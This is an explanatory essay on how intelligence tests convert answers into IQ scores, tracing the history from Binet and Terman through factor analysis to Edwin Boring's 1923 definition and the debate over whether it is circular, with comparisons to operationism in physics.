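# Intelligence as what intelligence tests measure: the definition, the charge of circularity, and its use on people, animals and machines

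## How does an intelligence test turn answers into an IQ?

Intelligence tests are standard sets of tasks, with fixed scoring rules, that psychologists use to rank people by general mental ability. The result is usually an intelligence quotient, or IQ, a number on a scale where the comparison group averages 100. Schools use IQs to place pupils, clinicians use them in diagnosing intellectual disability, and researchers compare them with income and job performance. Psychologists have offered many definitions of intelligence but agreed on none. In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring proposed defining it, as a starting point, as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. Critics have complained ever since that this is circular. Many people have nonetheless worked as if the definition were true, with schoolchildren, with animals and lately with artificial intelligence (AI) models.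 To judge the definition, one has to know how a test turns a person's answers into an IQ.

### A scale for the schools of Paris

The first workable intelligence test grew out of a problem in French schools. In October 1904 the Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission on the schooling of children who could not keep up. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916) recounts that the commission ruled that no child should be moved from an ordinary school to a special class without an examination, but did not specify what the examiner should do. Doctors already classified such children as "idiots", "imbeciles" or "feeble-minded", then technical terms, but they relied on impression. One child arrived at an asylum with four certificates, each carrying a different label. Alfred Binet, a psychologist, and Théodore Simon, a psychiatrist, wanted a procedure whose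 result would not depend on who the examiner was.

Their answer was a series of short tasks in order of difficulty, which Binet (1905) describes in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match in front of the child to see whether the eyes follow it. In harder tasks, the child has to prefer a piece of chocolate to a cube of white wood, unwrap a sweet, find the window in a picture, repeat three digits read out at two per second, and tell which of two identical-looking boxes is heavier. Binet left out reading and writing because he wanted to measure judgement, not schooling. One of his traps comes after several real questions about the picture, when the examiner asks in the same tone, "Where is the patapoum?", and notes whether the child points at something.

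According to Binet, the scale strictly speaking gives only "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", rather than a measurement, because intellectual qualities can't be laid end to end as lengths can. He thought a classification was as good as a measurement for practical purposes.

### From mental age to a quotient

Binet and Simon tried out their tasks on children of different ages. They kept a task if the pass rate climbed steeply with age and if children already known to be bright passed it more often than dull children of the same age. Some prior opinion about who was bright therefore went into the test from the start. They assigned each task to the age at which roughly two thirds to three quarters of children could do it.

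By 1908 Binet and Simon had groups of tasks for each year from three to thirteen. A three-year-old was expected to point to the nose, eyes and mouth and repeat two digits. A seven-year-old had to copy a diamond and repeat five digits, and a nine-year-old had to give change from 20 sous. A thirteen-year-old looked at a folded sheet with a notch marked on one edge and had to draw where the holes would be once the notch was cut out and the sheet unfolded.

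A child's mental age was the highest year at which the child failed no more than one task, plus a year for every five tasks passed above that level. Binet and Simon give the example of Jean, aged nine, who fails two of the nine-year tasks and two of the ten-year tasks. Jean therefore starts at eight, but has passed six tasks above that level, which adds a year and gives a mental age of nine, exactly average. Binet and Simon admitted that the rule was arbitrary and that a different one could have given quite different results.

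Mental age means little without the child's real age, since being a year behind is a bigger matter at six than at twelve. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing one by the other. Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, explains the purpose: mental age grows as the child grows, and the quotient was meant to pick out something about the individual that stays put. Multiplied by 100, this is the ratio IQ:

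IQ = 100 × mental age / chronological age

Lewis Terman at Stanford University made the ratio IQ famous by rebuilding Binet's scale for American children. *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale*, by Terman, Lyman and colleagues, reports tests of about 1,000 schoolchildren, all within two months of a birthday. Over three successive revisions, the team moved tasks up and down the scale and changed the pass marks until the median child of each age had a mental age equal to their real age. The average IQ is therefore 100 because the team adjusted the scale to make it so, not because they discovered it about children.

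A lag of one year in mental age at six turned out to be as unusual as a lag of 18 months at nine or two years at twelve. Dividing mental age by actual age gives 5/6, 7.5/9 and 10/12, each of which is an IQ of 83, so the division does seem to make scores comparable between children of different ages.

The ratio doesn't work for adults, because performance on the tasks improves through childhood and then levels off. Terman's "average adult" had a mental age between 15 and 17, so an ordinary forty-year-old with a mental age of 16 would have an IQ of 40. David Wechsler, an American psychologist who published a scale for adults in 1939, dropped the division and scored people by how far they stood above or below others of the same age. Psychologists call the result a deviation IQ. All the major tests now use it, though the word "quotient" remains from the older method.

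### One conversion, worked through

Suppose a woman of 30 takes a test and earns 46 points. That is her raw score, and by itself it is meaningless. The publisher has already given the same test to a norm group, the sample of people whose results fix what any score means. In that sample, people of her age averaged 40 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 5. Her z-score is her distance from the average in standard deviations:

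z = (46 − 40) / 5 = 1.2

The publisher then stretches the scale so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15:

IQ = 100 + 15z = 100 + 15 × 1.2 = 118

Publishers fit the scores to a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, and on that curve about 88% of people lie below a z-score of 1.2. She is at the 88th percentile. (On a real test the examiner goes through printed tables or software, first converting each part of the test and then the sum of the parts, but the principle is the same.)

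Suppose a person from another age band also earns 46 points, and that this band averages 43 with the same spread. This person's z is 0.6, which gives an IQ of 109 and a percentile of 73. Even if both people gave identical answers, their IQs would differ, because an IQ is only a rank within a norm group. For the same reason, an IQ of 118 doesn't mean 18% more intelligence than average. Tests are scaled so that about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130.

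A person's IQ therefore depends heavily on the norm group. For the WAIS-5, the 2024 edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, this group consisted of 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, tested between February 2023 and January 2024 and matched to the United States census by sex, ethnicity, education and region. According to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, each age band up to 69 contained 180 people and each older band 100. In a group of 180, one would expect about four people to score above 130, so scores at the far ends of the scale are based on very few people and a smooth curve. Norms also become outdated because of the Flynn effect, the rise in raw scores since the early twentieth century, at about three IQ points per decade in many populations. A person who takes an old test therefore gets a higher IQ against old norms than against new ones.

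### Words, digits and patterns

Binet would still recognise much of the content. In a vocabulary task, the examiner says a word and asks what it means; Terman had twelve-year-olds explain "pity" and "envy". In digit span, the examiner reads out a string of digits for the person to repeat, then another to repeat backwards. Terman's top level, "superior adult", required eight digits forwards and seven backwards.

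Matrix puzzles came later. In a simple one, the top row of a three-by-three grid holds one circle, then two, then three. The middle row does the same with squares. The bottom row has one triangle, two triangles and an empty cell, and the person picks the missing piece from a set of options. Harder puzzles combine several rules, so the shading might change down the columns while the number of shapes changes along the rows. Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John Raven published in 1938, consists entirely of these puzzles. It needs no reading and hardly any instructions, which made it popular with researchers who test people who speak different languages.

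The Wechsler tests, by contrast, mix many kinds of task. There is one for adults, the WAIS, and one for children, the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC). An examiner gives them to one person at a time. Pearson's *WAIS 5 overview brochure* lists a testing time of 45 minutes for the seven subtests used to calculate the full-scale IQ, the overall score.

### Scores that rise together

The usual justification for combining scores on digits and definitions into one number starts from correlation. To correlate two tests, take each person's z-score on both, multiply the two, and average the products over everyone. If people who are above average on one test tend to be above average on the other, most products are positive and so is the correlation, r. It is 1 when the two sets of z-scores match exactly, 0 when knowing one score doesn't help you predict whether the other will be high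 or low, and negative when high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Terman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between children's IQs and their teachers' judgements of their school work, with serious disagreements in a fair number of individual cases.

The same statistic shows whether a test agrees with itself. Reliability is the consistency of scores over repeated measurement, and one way to estimate it is to test people twice and correlate the results. Terman's team had retests for only 18 children, two to four years apart, and none had moved by more than 8 points. Better evidence comes from 186 people who took both the WAIS-5 and its predecessor, the WAIS-IV, about four weeks apart on average. Their full-scale IQs correlated 0.92. If one treats that as the reliability, the typical error in a single score is

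15 × √(1 − 0.92) ≈ 4.2 points

and the woman with an IQ of 118 should think of it as something between 110 and 126. This is impressive by the standards of psychology. It is no evidence that the test measures intelligence, though. A tape measure around the skull would beat 0.92 with ease.

Now correlate different tests with each other. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic clean, but their size is realistic.

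| | Vocabulary | Matrices | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Matrices | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Digit span | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive. People who are good at defining words tend to be better than average at pattern puzzles and at repeating digits. Large samples from the general population show the same pattern across all sorts of mental tests. It could have been otherwise. If time spent on books took time away from puzzles, for example, some correlations might be negative. Psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. It is about as well established as anything in the field, but they disagree about its cause.

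### The letter g

The English psychologist Charles Spearman had seen the pattern in children's marks across unrelated school subjects. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he argued that all such performances draw on a single general ability, alongside abilities specific to each task. The general ability became known as g, for general factor.

Factor analysis is the method that grew out of this idea. It models the correlations among many tests as due to a few unobserved variables, the factors. The correlation between a test and a factor is the test's loading. Suppose a single factor is all that connects the three tests in the table. Then the correlation between any two of them must equal the product of their loadings, and one can work backwards:

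(vocabulary loading)² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

So vocabulary has a loading of 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for matrices and 0.6 for digit span, and multiplying these two gives the 0.42 in the table. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that goes with the factor, which here is 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. Psychologists call a test with a high loading, such as vocabulary, "highly g-loaded". The exact fit is not evidence for a single factor, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. With a dozen tests, twelve loadings have to reproduce 66 correlations, and a single factor can fail to do so.

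A single general factor, g, usually cannot account for all the correlations between tests. Vocabulary and general knowledge correlate more strongly than their loadings on g predict, and so do memory tasks, so researchers add further factors for these clusters. In 1941 Raymond Cattell proposed separating fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which draws on knowledge and education. John Horn later extended the list to nine or ten broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed decades of existing data and arranged the results in three layers. The Cattell-Horn and Carroll models were combined in 1999 as Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC. Its bottom layer contains some seventy narrow abilities, such as spelling or finding a rule from examples. Above them are about ten broad abilities, with g at the top, although Horn never accepted that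 the top layer was needed.

The WISC-V, the fifth edition of the children's test, follows this map closely. *Measurement Invariance of the WISC-V across a Clinical Sample of Children*, a study of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a matched control group, lists the test's ten primary subtests, two for each of five broad abilities.

| Broad ability | Subtests | What the child does |
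|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Similarities, Vocabulary | Says how two things are alike; defines words |
| Visual-spatial | Block Design, Visual Puzzles | Copies patterns with blocks; picks pieces that form a figure |
| Fluid reasoning | Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights | Completes a pattern; balances a pictured scale |
| Working memory | Digit Span, Picture Span | Repeats digits; recalls pictures in order |
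| Processing speed | Coding, Symbol Search | Copies symbols from a key; scans rows for a symbol, both against the clock |

*Structural validity of the German WISC-V beyond primary assessment* describes growing criticism of the five factors from researchers independent of the publisher. One complaint is that the publisher relied only on confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a structure chosen in advance fits the data, and neglected exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a structure without specifying one first. The dispute is mostly about the middle layer. *The Internal Structure of the WISC-V in Chile* reports much wider agreement on a general factor at the top.

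The full-scale IQ is a total over seven chosen subtests, so it differs from g, which is a variable estimated from correlations. In practice the two rank people in much the same order because the subtests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern called the positive manifold. When the parts correlate, totals over different selections of them correlate even more strongly. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* notes that the WAIS-5 cut the number of subtests behind the full-scale IQ from ten to seven. The old and new editions correlate at 0.92 despite that change, partly because they share many tasks.

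## What did Boring mean by "intelligence is what the tests test"?

Boring proposed his definition during a public row over the United States Army's intelligence tests. When the country entered the First World War in April 1917, a group of psychologists led by Robert Yerkes offered to sort the recruits by intelligence. Yerkes (1918) reported in *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* that committees had the methods ready by August. There were two main group tests, Alpha for men who could read English and Beta for men who couldn't, and examiners gave them to about 1.7 million recruits. *Psychologists Go to War*, a history from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, gives the original aim as "segregating and eliminating the mentally incompetent".

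Boring was one of the examiners. The encyclopedia entry *Boring, Edwin Garrigues* notes that he did not help design the tests but ran the examining at Camp Upton, a large centre for new recruits on Long Island. After the war Yerkes asked him to analyse the data and help prepare the 890-page report, which came out in 1921. In 1923 he was a Harvard psychologist in his thirties who knew the army figures unusually well. Colleagues came to call him "Mr. Psychology" because of his long career as experimenter, editor and historian, as Stevens (1973) recalls in *Edwin Garrigues Boring*.

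### A nation of fourteen-year-olds

Most of the trouble came from one of those figures, the average score of white draftees converted into a mental age. Arnold-Forster, in *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy*, quotes it from the army report as 13.08 years. Psychologists had previously put the average adult at about sixteen. Popular writers rounded the new figure to fourteen and concluded that most Americans had the minds of children. Lothrop Stoddard, a historian and white supremacist, used the figure to argue for government by a "Neo-Aristocracy". Yerkes, in a foreword to Carl Brigham's *A Study of American Intelligence*, warned citizens about "the menace of race deterioration".

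Psychologists had no agreed definition of intelligence. In 1921, almost every contributor to "Intelligence and Its Measurement", a symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, had given a different one. Thorndike defined intellect as the ability to respond well to a situation, judged by "truth or fact". Colvin defined intelligence as the capacity to learn, and Pintner defined it as the ability to adapt to relatively new situations. Thurstone defined it as the capacity to hold back an instinctive response before it has fully formed and to reshape it using imagination.

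They also disagreed about what a test score stood for. Thorndike pointed out that the best child in a thousand at mental multiplication won't be the best at verbal puzzles. He thought the idea that testers had measured one general power behind every intellectual task contradicted everything known about the intellect. He wanted psychologists to claim only that scores predict how well people will do at other intellectual work. Colvin regarded general intelligence as an average of many different factors. Thurstone wasn't sure that anybody had ever measured intelligence as such.

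Terman (1921), who had rebuilt Binet's scale, warned in the symposium against a definition close to the one Boring would offer two years later. He argued that psychologists should not define intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale, because no scale covers every kind of material at every level. If new tests only have to agree with old ones, they will keep the old tests' gaps. Terman therefore wanted to check tests against outside criteria, but he didn't accept every criterion. He thought a low correlation with success as a streetcar driver was no reason to condemn a test. This is sensible advice, but deciding which criteria to reject requires some idea of what intelligence is.

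### Lippmann and Terman

In the autumn of 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in six articles for the *New Republic*. His main target was Terman, who, according to Boring's (1959) *Lewis Madison Terman*, did more than any other psychologist to make the IQ a household word. In *Debunking Intelligence Experts*, Lippmann (1922) called the average mental age of fourteen "nonsense", because the average adult can't be less intelligent than the average adult. The old standard of sixteen rested on a few hundred Californians at most (the army report counted only 62), so Lippmann thought the army had only discredited that standard, without discovering anything about Americans.

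Lippmann also made the more basic objection that testers had not shown that their tests measured intelligence. A tester guesses which puzzles might call for intelligence, keeps those that sort children by age, and ends up with a ranking. Lippmann compared this to sorting gravel without scales, by holding a pebble in each hand and judging which is heavier. He then imagined a committee that measures "athletic capacity" with an hour of sprinting, jumping, throwing at a target and clock golf. Champions would probably outscore poor athletes, but to prove that the hour measured athletic ability, the committee would have to show that people who scored well also did well in actual sports. Lippmann accepted that people who did well on one intelligence test tended to do well on others, and that scores held fairly steady from year to year. He took this as evidence of some real capacity, but thought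 it might be a capacity for dealing with life or only for passing tests. He was happy for schools to use the tests to place children in classes, provided nobody took the result for a measure of inborn worth.

Terman's *In Defense of IQ Testing*, published that December, replied with heavy sarcasm and compared Lippmann to William Jennings Bryan, the politician who was campaigning against the teaching of evolution. On the army average, Terman had the stronger argument. Psychologists had given the army tests to large groups of schoolchildren, and on every test the average draftee scored below the average fourteen-year-old. The figure therefore didn't depend on the 62 adults, and it isn't nonsense to say that grown men do about as well as schoolchildren on a particular set of tasks.

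Terman's reply to Lippmann about time limits did not address Lippmann's objection. Lippmann pointed out that the army set the limits so that no more than about 5% of an average group could finish, and then announced that 4.5% of recruits were "A" men. With more time, there would have been more of them. Terman replied that when 510 men took the tests on normal time and on double time, the two sets of scores correlated 0.965. But this shows only that the men stayed in nearly the same order. The correlation would be just as high if every man had gained twenty points, so it doesn't show how many would have passed a fixed mark.

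Terman conceded more on the basic objection than his tone suggested. He wrote that testers would readily agree they were measuring "native ability plus other things", in proportions nobody had settled. He added that whether the tests' success in classifying schoolchildren showed that they measured intelligence perhaps depended on how one defined it.

### The definition and its conditions

The *New Republic* published Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* on 6 June 1923. According to a note at the end, the article was not a reply to Lippmann's "latest series", because Boring had written it before that series appeared. The series was presumably the three further articles that Lippmann had published in May. It is unclear from the note whether Boring had the original six in mind. Arnold-Forster reads the piece as an implicit answer to them, and Boring does address several of their points,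 though Lippmann's name appears only in the note.

Boring starts with what testers had observed. People differ greatly in how well they do on an intelligence test, can't change their scores much by trying harder, and rank in roughly the same order on a second test. Adults' scores stay about the same. Children's scores rise until some age between ten and twenty, fourteen on average, while the children keep their places relative to one another. Boring's definition is the first part of his answer to what these facts mean. Psychologists who treat intelligence "as a measurable capacity" must "at the start" take it to be the ability to do well in such a test.

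Boring grants that intelligence ordinarily means something much broader, and his definition covers only the part that psychologists could measure. He calls it narrow and means it to hold "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". It lets a psychologist report facts about scores without first choosing among the definitions given by Thorndike, Colvin, Pintner and Thurstone.

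Boring also wished that his colleagues had picked another word. Six months earlier, Ernest McCullough, a lay critic, had asked them to do so and suggested "mental acumen". McCullough (1922), in *Can Intelligence Be Measured*, argued that the average man takes intelligence to include knowledge and experience, and will therefore misunderstand any announcement that he is short of it. Boring thought a more technical term would have been better but that it was too late: "The damage is done". He was harsher about "mental age" and "mental growth", which make it sound as if the whole mind stops developing at fourteen. Skill and knowledge presumably keep accumulating throughout adult life, and he thought the claim that mental growth stops could be true "only of intelligence as the tests test it".

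This leaves Lippmann's question open. If intelligence is by definition what the tests test, we can no longer ask whether the tests measure it, but we can still ask whether people with high scores deal better with life. Boring's definition makes that an empirical question, and his article offers hardly any evidence on it.

### From a score to a common factor

Boring extends the definition by correlation. To find out how another capacity is related to intelligence, a researcher gives many people an intelligence test, measures the other capacity in the same people, and correlates the results. If the correlation is "60 percent", Boring writes, we won't be far wrong to think of the capacity as 60% intelligence and 40% some special ability.

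This is a mistake. The share of variation that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If intelligence is the test score, the capacity in Boring's example is 36% intelligence and 64% other things. Intelligence would account for 60% only if the correlation were about 0.77.

Boring's figure holds if the intelligence test is itself an imperfect measure, and a single underlying ability accounts for 60% of the variation in the test and 60% in the other capacity. Each then has a loading of √0.6, about 0.77, on that ability. Multiplying the two loadings gives a correlation of 0.6 between test and capacity, as Boring supposed. But intelligence would then be an underlying ability that the test measures imperfectly, whereas a paragraph earlier he had introduced it as whatever the test tests.

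Boring then points out that no satisfactory intelligence test used only one kind of task. The army tests, for example, were batteries of smaller tests, each of which seemed to call for a special ability, such as arithmetic or seeing how words are related. The small tests correlated less highly with one another than complete batteries did. Boring adopts Spearman's explanation that each small test draws on intelligence, the "common factor", and on a special ability of its own. When the tester adds up the scores, the special abilities are supposed to cancel out and leave the common factor.

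The arithmetic works if one grants the assumptions. In the invented example of vocabulary, matrices and digit span, the single factor accounted for about half of the variation in each test on average, and it accounts for about three quarters of the variation in their total. With ten tests, each loading 0.7, it accounts for about 90%. But the special abilities have to be unrelated to one another. If schooling or quick handwriting raises scores on several tests, its effects will add up in the total along with those of everything else the tests share.

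The sum also doesn't show whether the shared part is one ability. Colvin knew that the tests correlated but still took general intelligence to be an average of many factors. Boring is careful at first, writing that the results "are explained by saying" that there is a common factor, and that the special abilities "are supposed to" cancel out. By the end of the passage he states flatly that intelligence can be demonstrated only in connection with some special ability, and that nobody has a test for pure intelligence. He drew this conclusion from a set of correlations that were lower than those between whole batteries.

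### Power and the machine

Boring next compares intelligence to power in physics, which is the amount of work done in a given time. He calls the comparison useful and "approximately correct". A special ability is like a machine that uses the power for a particular purpose. The machine can't run without power, and the power can be observed only through some machine, so Boring thinks it pointless to argue about which matters more.

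Boring uses the comparison to answer people who complained that the tests were unfair to slow, accurate workers. If intelligence is power, these workers have less of it. They climb the hill in low gear and still reach the top, but only after their stronger rivals have moved on. If they have a smoother ride, that is a separate, special ability. Boring mentions competent army surgeons who had scored low on the tests. He says the power view implies only that they had become competent relatively late. One could check this by looking up when they qualified, but he doesn't report that anyone did.

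The argument works only if one already accepts timed tests as the standard. Most intelligence tests were timed, so their scores measured work done in a given time, and a definition taken from them was bound to include speed. *The secret of quick thinking*, a history of mental speed in America from 1890 to 1925, argues that the first timed tests did more to create a new idea of mental efficiency than to formalise an old one. Colvin and Thurstone had both complained in 1921 that quick tests undervalued deliberate thinkers. If somebody had built the slower test that Colvin wanted and it had ranked people differently, Boring's definition would have given no reason to prefer one ranking to the other, since both tests would have measured intelligence by that definition. The army's experiment with double time suggests that extra time made little difference to how people ranked on those particular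 tests.

### Settled at five

Boring was much calmer than Stoddard about the average mental age. He remarked that in height, Americans are a nation of twenty-year-olds. If a capacity reaches its full size in adolescence, the average adult will have as much of it as the average adolescent, and nobody had shown that the average American's mental age ought to be sixteen or that it was sixteen in other nations. This answers the alarm better than Lippmann's charge of nonsense, because Boring accepted the measurement and explained why it needn't worry anyone. But he assumed that the capacity stops growing at about fourteen. The army figure came from comparing grown men with schoolchildren, so if the children had gone to better schools, some of the apparent halt in growth could be a difference between generations.

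Boring draws a bolder conclusion about young children. Because tests become fairly accurate at about age five and children mostly keep their rank from then on, it would seem that intelligence "is predetermined at five years of age". In his closing summary he softens this to "largely". According to Terman, the correlation between repeated tests of the same children, taken days to years apart, was nearly always above 0.80. With a correlation of 0.8, children keep their rank only loosely. A child who first scores 115 can expect to score about 112 the next time, give or take a typical error of nine points.

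Even a perfectly steady rank wouldn't show that nothing could change it. Lippmann had made the point with a boy whose weight is compared each year with the average for his age. If he stays at 101 or 102% of the average, a careless observer might conclude that diet doesn't affect his weight. Most children stay in much the same home from one year to the next, so steady circumstances could produce steady ranks. Boring's statement that no man can add ten percent to his IQ "by taking thought" fits the evidence that trying harder doesn't help. But retesting children in their usual surroundings can't show whether better schooling would help.

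Boring was far more cautious about inheritance. He declined to say whether a child's rank was fixed in infancy, in the womb or in the "germ plasm", the hereditary material. Believers in heredity relied heavily on the histories of families such as the Jukes and the Kallikaks, in which feeble-mindedness seemed to run for generations. Boring pointed out that the children in these families also grew up in wretched conditions. To settle the matter, psychologists would need correlations between parents and their offspring. Boring admitted that the authorities favored inheritance but preferred to wait for more research. Anyone who blames a man's low scores entirely on his ancestors, he wrote, "is not stating an irrefutable fact". On this question he was closer to Lippmann than to Terman, who had just told the same magazine's readers that nearly all psychologists believed native ability counted very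 heavily.

### The slogan and the article

Boring's article does contain the sentence that people remember, "Intelligence is what the tests test". In context, it is a rule for starting a discussion, from a writer who disliked the word "intelligence" and thought special abilities "equally important" in mental life. Quoted alone, it sounds like a theory of what intelligence is, or a joke at the expense of people who wanted one. Arnold-Forster describes the article as an early account of operationism, the view that a scientific concept means no more than the operations that measure it. That description fits the opening paragraphs well enough but fits the rest badly, because a strict operationist would have no use for an unobserved power that drives many machines.

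By his closing summary, Boring is willing to say that intelligence is a common factor in many abilities, that it is something like power, and that testers can measure it roughly. If a score measures intelligence only roughly, intelligence must be distinct from the score. Boring also begins to use the factor to decide what counts as an intelligence test. He says that an animal's performance in a maze doesn't qualify unless correlations connect it with intelligence.

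Boring took the idea of a common factor from Spearman's explanation of the correlations, not from the definition, which is compatible with one ability, with twenty, or with Colvin's average. The 1921 symposium shows that well-informed psychologists rejected Spearman's explanation. Boring called for "more observation and less inference", but he had inferred a common factor by the fifth paragraph of his article.

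## Is the definition circular?

Defining intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test is literally circular, because the definition contains the word it defines. This is easy to fix by replacing "an intelligence test" with a list of tests, such as the Stanford-Binet and the army's Alpha and Beta. But critics who call the definition circular usually mean something else. Some complain that it makes "the tests measure intelligence" true but uninformative. Others complain that it gives no way to decide which tests belong on the list, or that it creates a separate intelligence for every test. Still others complain that people who adopt it soon go back to using the word "intelligence" in the ordinary way. Philosophers worked out much of this in a debate about physics that Boring's Harvard colleague Percy Bridgman started in 1927.

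### Bridgman's rulers

Bridgman was an experimental physicist who produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to work out what it meant to say he had reached them (Hasok Chang, *Operationalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). Einstein's theory of relativity had also shaken him. Physicists had talked for centuries about distant events happening at the same time, and Einstein pointed out that the phrase had no fixed meaning until somebody specified how to check.

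Bridgman concluded in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", and operationism grew out of this sentence. His main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the moon by timing light on its way there and back. Bridgman thought these were strictly two concepts and should have two names. He accepted a single name as a practical convenience if the two methods gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both could be used, but he didn't think this agreement proved that they measured the same thing.

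Boring had published his definition of intelligence four years earlier, and Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, calls Boring's views of that period "proto-operationism". In 1934 Boring discussed Bridgman's book in a graduate seminar. One student, S. S. Stevens, published two papers the following year urging psychologists to define all their concepts by public, repeatable operations. Stevens promised "the revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". The psychologist Sigmund Koch later recalled that within a few years "virtually everyone in psychology" was an operationist of some kind.

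By 1936 Bridgman had privately dissociated himself from Stevens, and in 1953 he told a symposium that he had "created a Frankenstein". Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, explains why operationism suited psychology badly. Bridgman was asking what length is, and nobody doubted that length exists or that a ruler measures it. Psychologists faced a different problem, because many people doubted that a paper-and-pencil test could measure intelligence at all. Green thinks operationism may well have simply given psychologists a name for the defence of intelligence testing that they had used since the 1920s, in which case they had "the wrong answer to the wrong problem".

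### An empty sentence

If a concept is nothing more than a method of measurement, the method is automatically valid. The philosopher Donald Gillies made this objection to operationism in 1972, and it applies directly to Boring's definition, under which "intelligence tests measure intelligence" means only that the tests measure the capacity to do well in the tests.

This is true, but every definition makes some sentence trivial. "A triangle has three sides" is trivial too, and that is no problem for geometry. The important question is whether other sentences still have content, which we can check by substituting the definition into them. "Intelligent children get better marks at school" becomes "children who do well in the tests get better marks at school", which might have been false. Boring's observation that children mostly keep their rank from year to year also still has content. "He failed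 the test because he isn't intelligent" loses most of its content. It becomes "he failed the test because he lacks the capacity to do well in it", which tells us little more than that he would probably fail again and that the cause wasn't something temporary, such as a headache.

More seriously, nobody who accepts the definition can say the test is wrong. Green gives the example of Edward Tolman, a Berkeley psychologist who wanted an operational measure of hunger. Tolman counted how often a rat would cross an electrified grid to reach food. The number of crossings rose until the rat had gone 48 hours without eating, stayed about level until 96 hours, and then fell. If the crossings define hunger, a rat gets less hungry after four days without food. Green calls this nonsense, since the rat is obviously getting weaker. But recognising it as nonsense requires some idea of hunger besides the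 crossings. Similarly, someone who objects that a verbal test underrates a child who is still learning English must have some idea of intelligence besides the score.

In 1945 the editor of the *Psychological Review* asked several psychologists and philosophers, along with Bridgman, what it could mean to improve a test if there was no criterion outside it. Boring answered that it means establishing that the test is equivalent to something else. Bridgman thought the first choice of operation only began a "spiral approximation", and the philosopher Herbert Feigl expected a long process of adjustment and redefinition. These answers are sensible, but they all require the tester to look beyond the test.

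So the complaint succeeds against anyone who means to keep the definition for good, but not against Boring's article, which offered it only "at the start". Uljana Feest, a philosopher who has written a history of operationism, thinks that the better operationists generally used definitions in this provisional way. In a passage that Chang quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes them as "partially and temporarily specifying their usage" of a concept, by naming the evidence they would accept for it. Her main example is memory. In an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, she said that researchers first identified implicit memory as the kind that priming tests reveal. In such a test, people who have recently seen a word may complete a fragment of it more easily, even if they don't remember seeing it. Researchers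 could use the test to pick out the phenomenon and then investigate what it was.

On Feest's reading, a test score is evidence of intelligence, so "the tests measure intelligence" is no longer an empty claim and could be false.

### Who draws up the list?

Applying Boring's definition requires knowing which tests are intelligence tests. A driving test and a spelling bee are both standard tasks with fixed scoring rules, and people differ in how well they do on them. Anyone who says that these measure something other than intelligence is relying on an idea of intelligence that the definition doesn't supply.

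Boring's rule that a new task must correlate with intelligence doesn't work for the first tests, because they have nothing to correlate with yet. Binet chose those tests partly by relying on existing opinions about which children were bright.

Akbay argues in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* that testers never got far beyond this beginning. When Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet in 1937, they judged the new version by how well it agreed with the old one. David Wechsler pointed out that a high correlation with an older test counts as evidence only if one already trusts the older test. He also thought it odd to check tests against school progress, since Binet had invented them to avoid relying on teachers' judgement, but he then used both kinds of evidence for his own scale.

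Circularity can also enter through a theory. Alan Kaufman based a children's test, the K-ABC, on ideas about how the brain processes information. Critics objected that it didn't measure the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. But that theory came from scores on earlier tests, so the critics were in effect using old tests to judge a new one designed on different principles.

The usual reply is that physicists once had the same problem with temperature. Early thermometer makers had no theory or definition of temperature to check their instruments against. They knew that fires were hot and ice was cold, and built devices that roughly agreed. According to Mapping Ignorance's summary of Chang's history, *How scientists made temperature measurable*, they still had to decide what could count as a fixed point and how to compare instruments. Better instruments led to a better understanding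 of heat, which led to better instruments. Perhaps intelligence testing can also begin with a rough idea and imperfect instruments.

Chang's best example is Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century potter. No existing thermometer worked in Wedgwood's kilns, which were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He noticed that pieces of clay shrank at these temperatures, and made a scale by assuming that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature above red heat. At first this was pure operationism, because the new scale had no connection to any other. But people wanted to know what Wedgwood's degrees meant in Fahrenheit, so he used the expansion of silver to convert between the two scales, and calculated that his air furnace reached 21,877°F.

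The chemist John Frederic Daniell didn't believe such numbers. Wedgwood's figures implied that silver melted at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Daniell replied that anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red. The small amount of extra fuel it took couldn't account for such a jump. These facts about fuel and melting metal didn't depend on any thermometer, so Daniell could use them to show that the measuring procedure had gone wrong, even though he had no trustworthy thermometer for kilns and no agreed theory of temperature.

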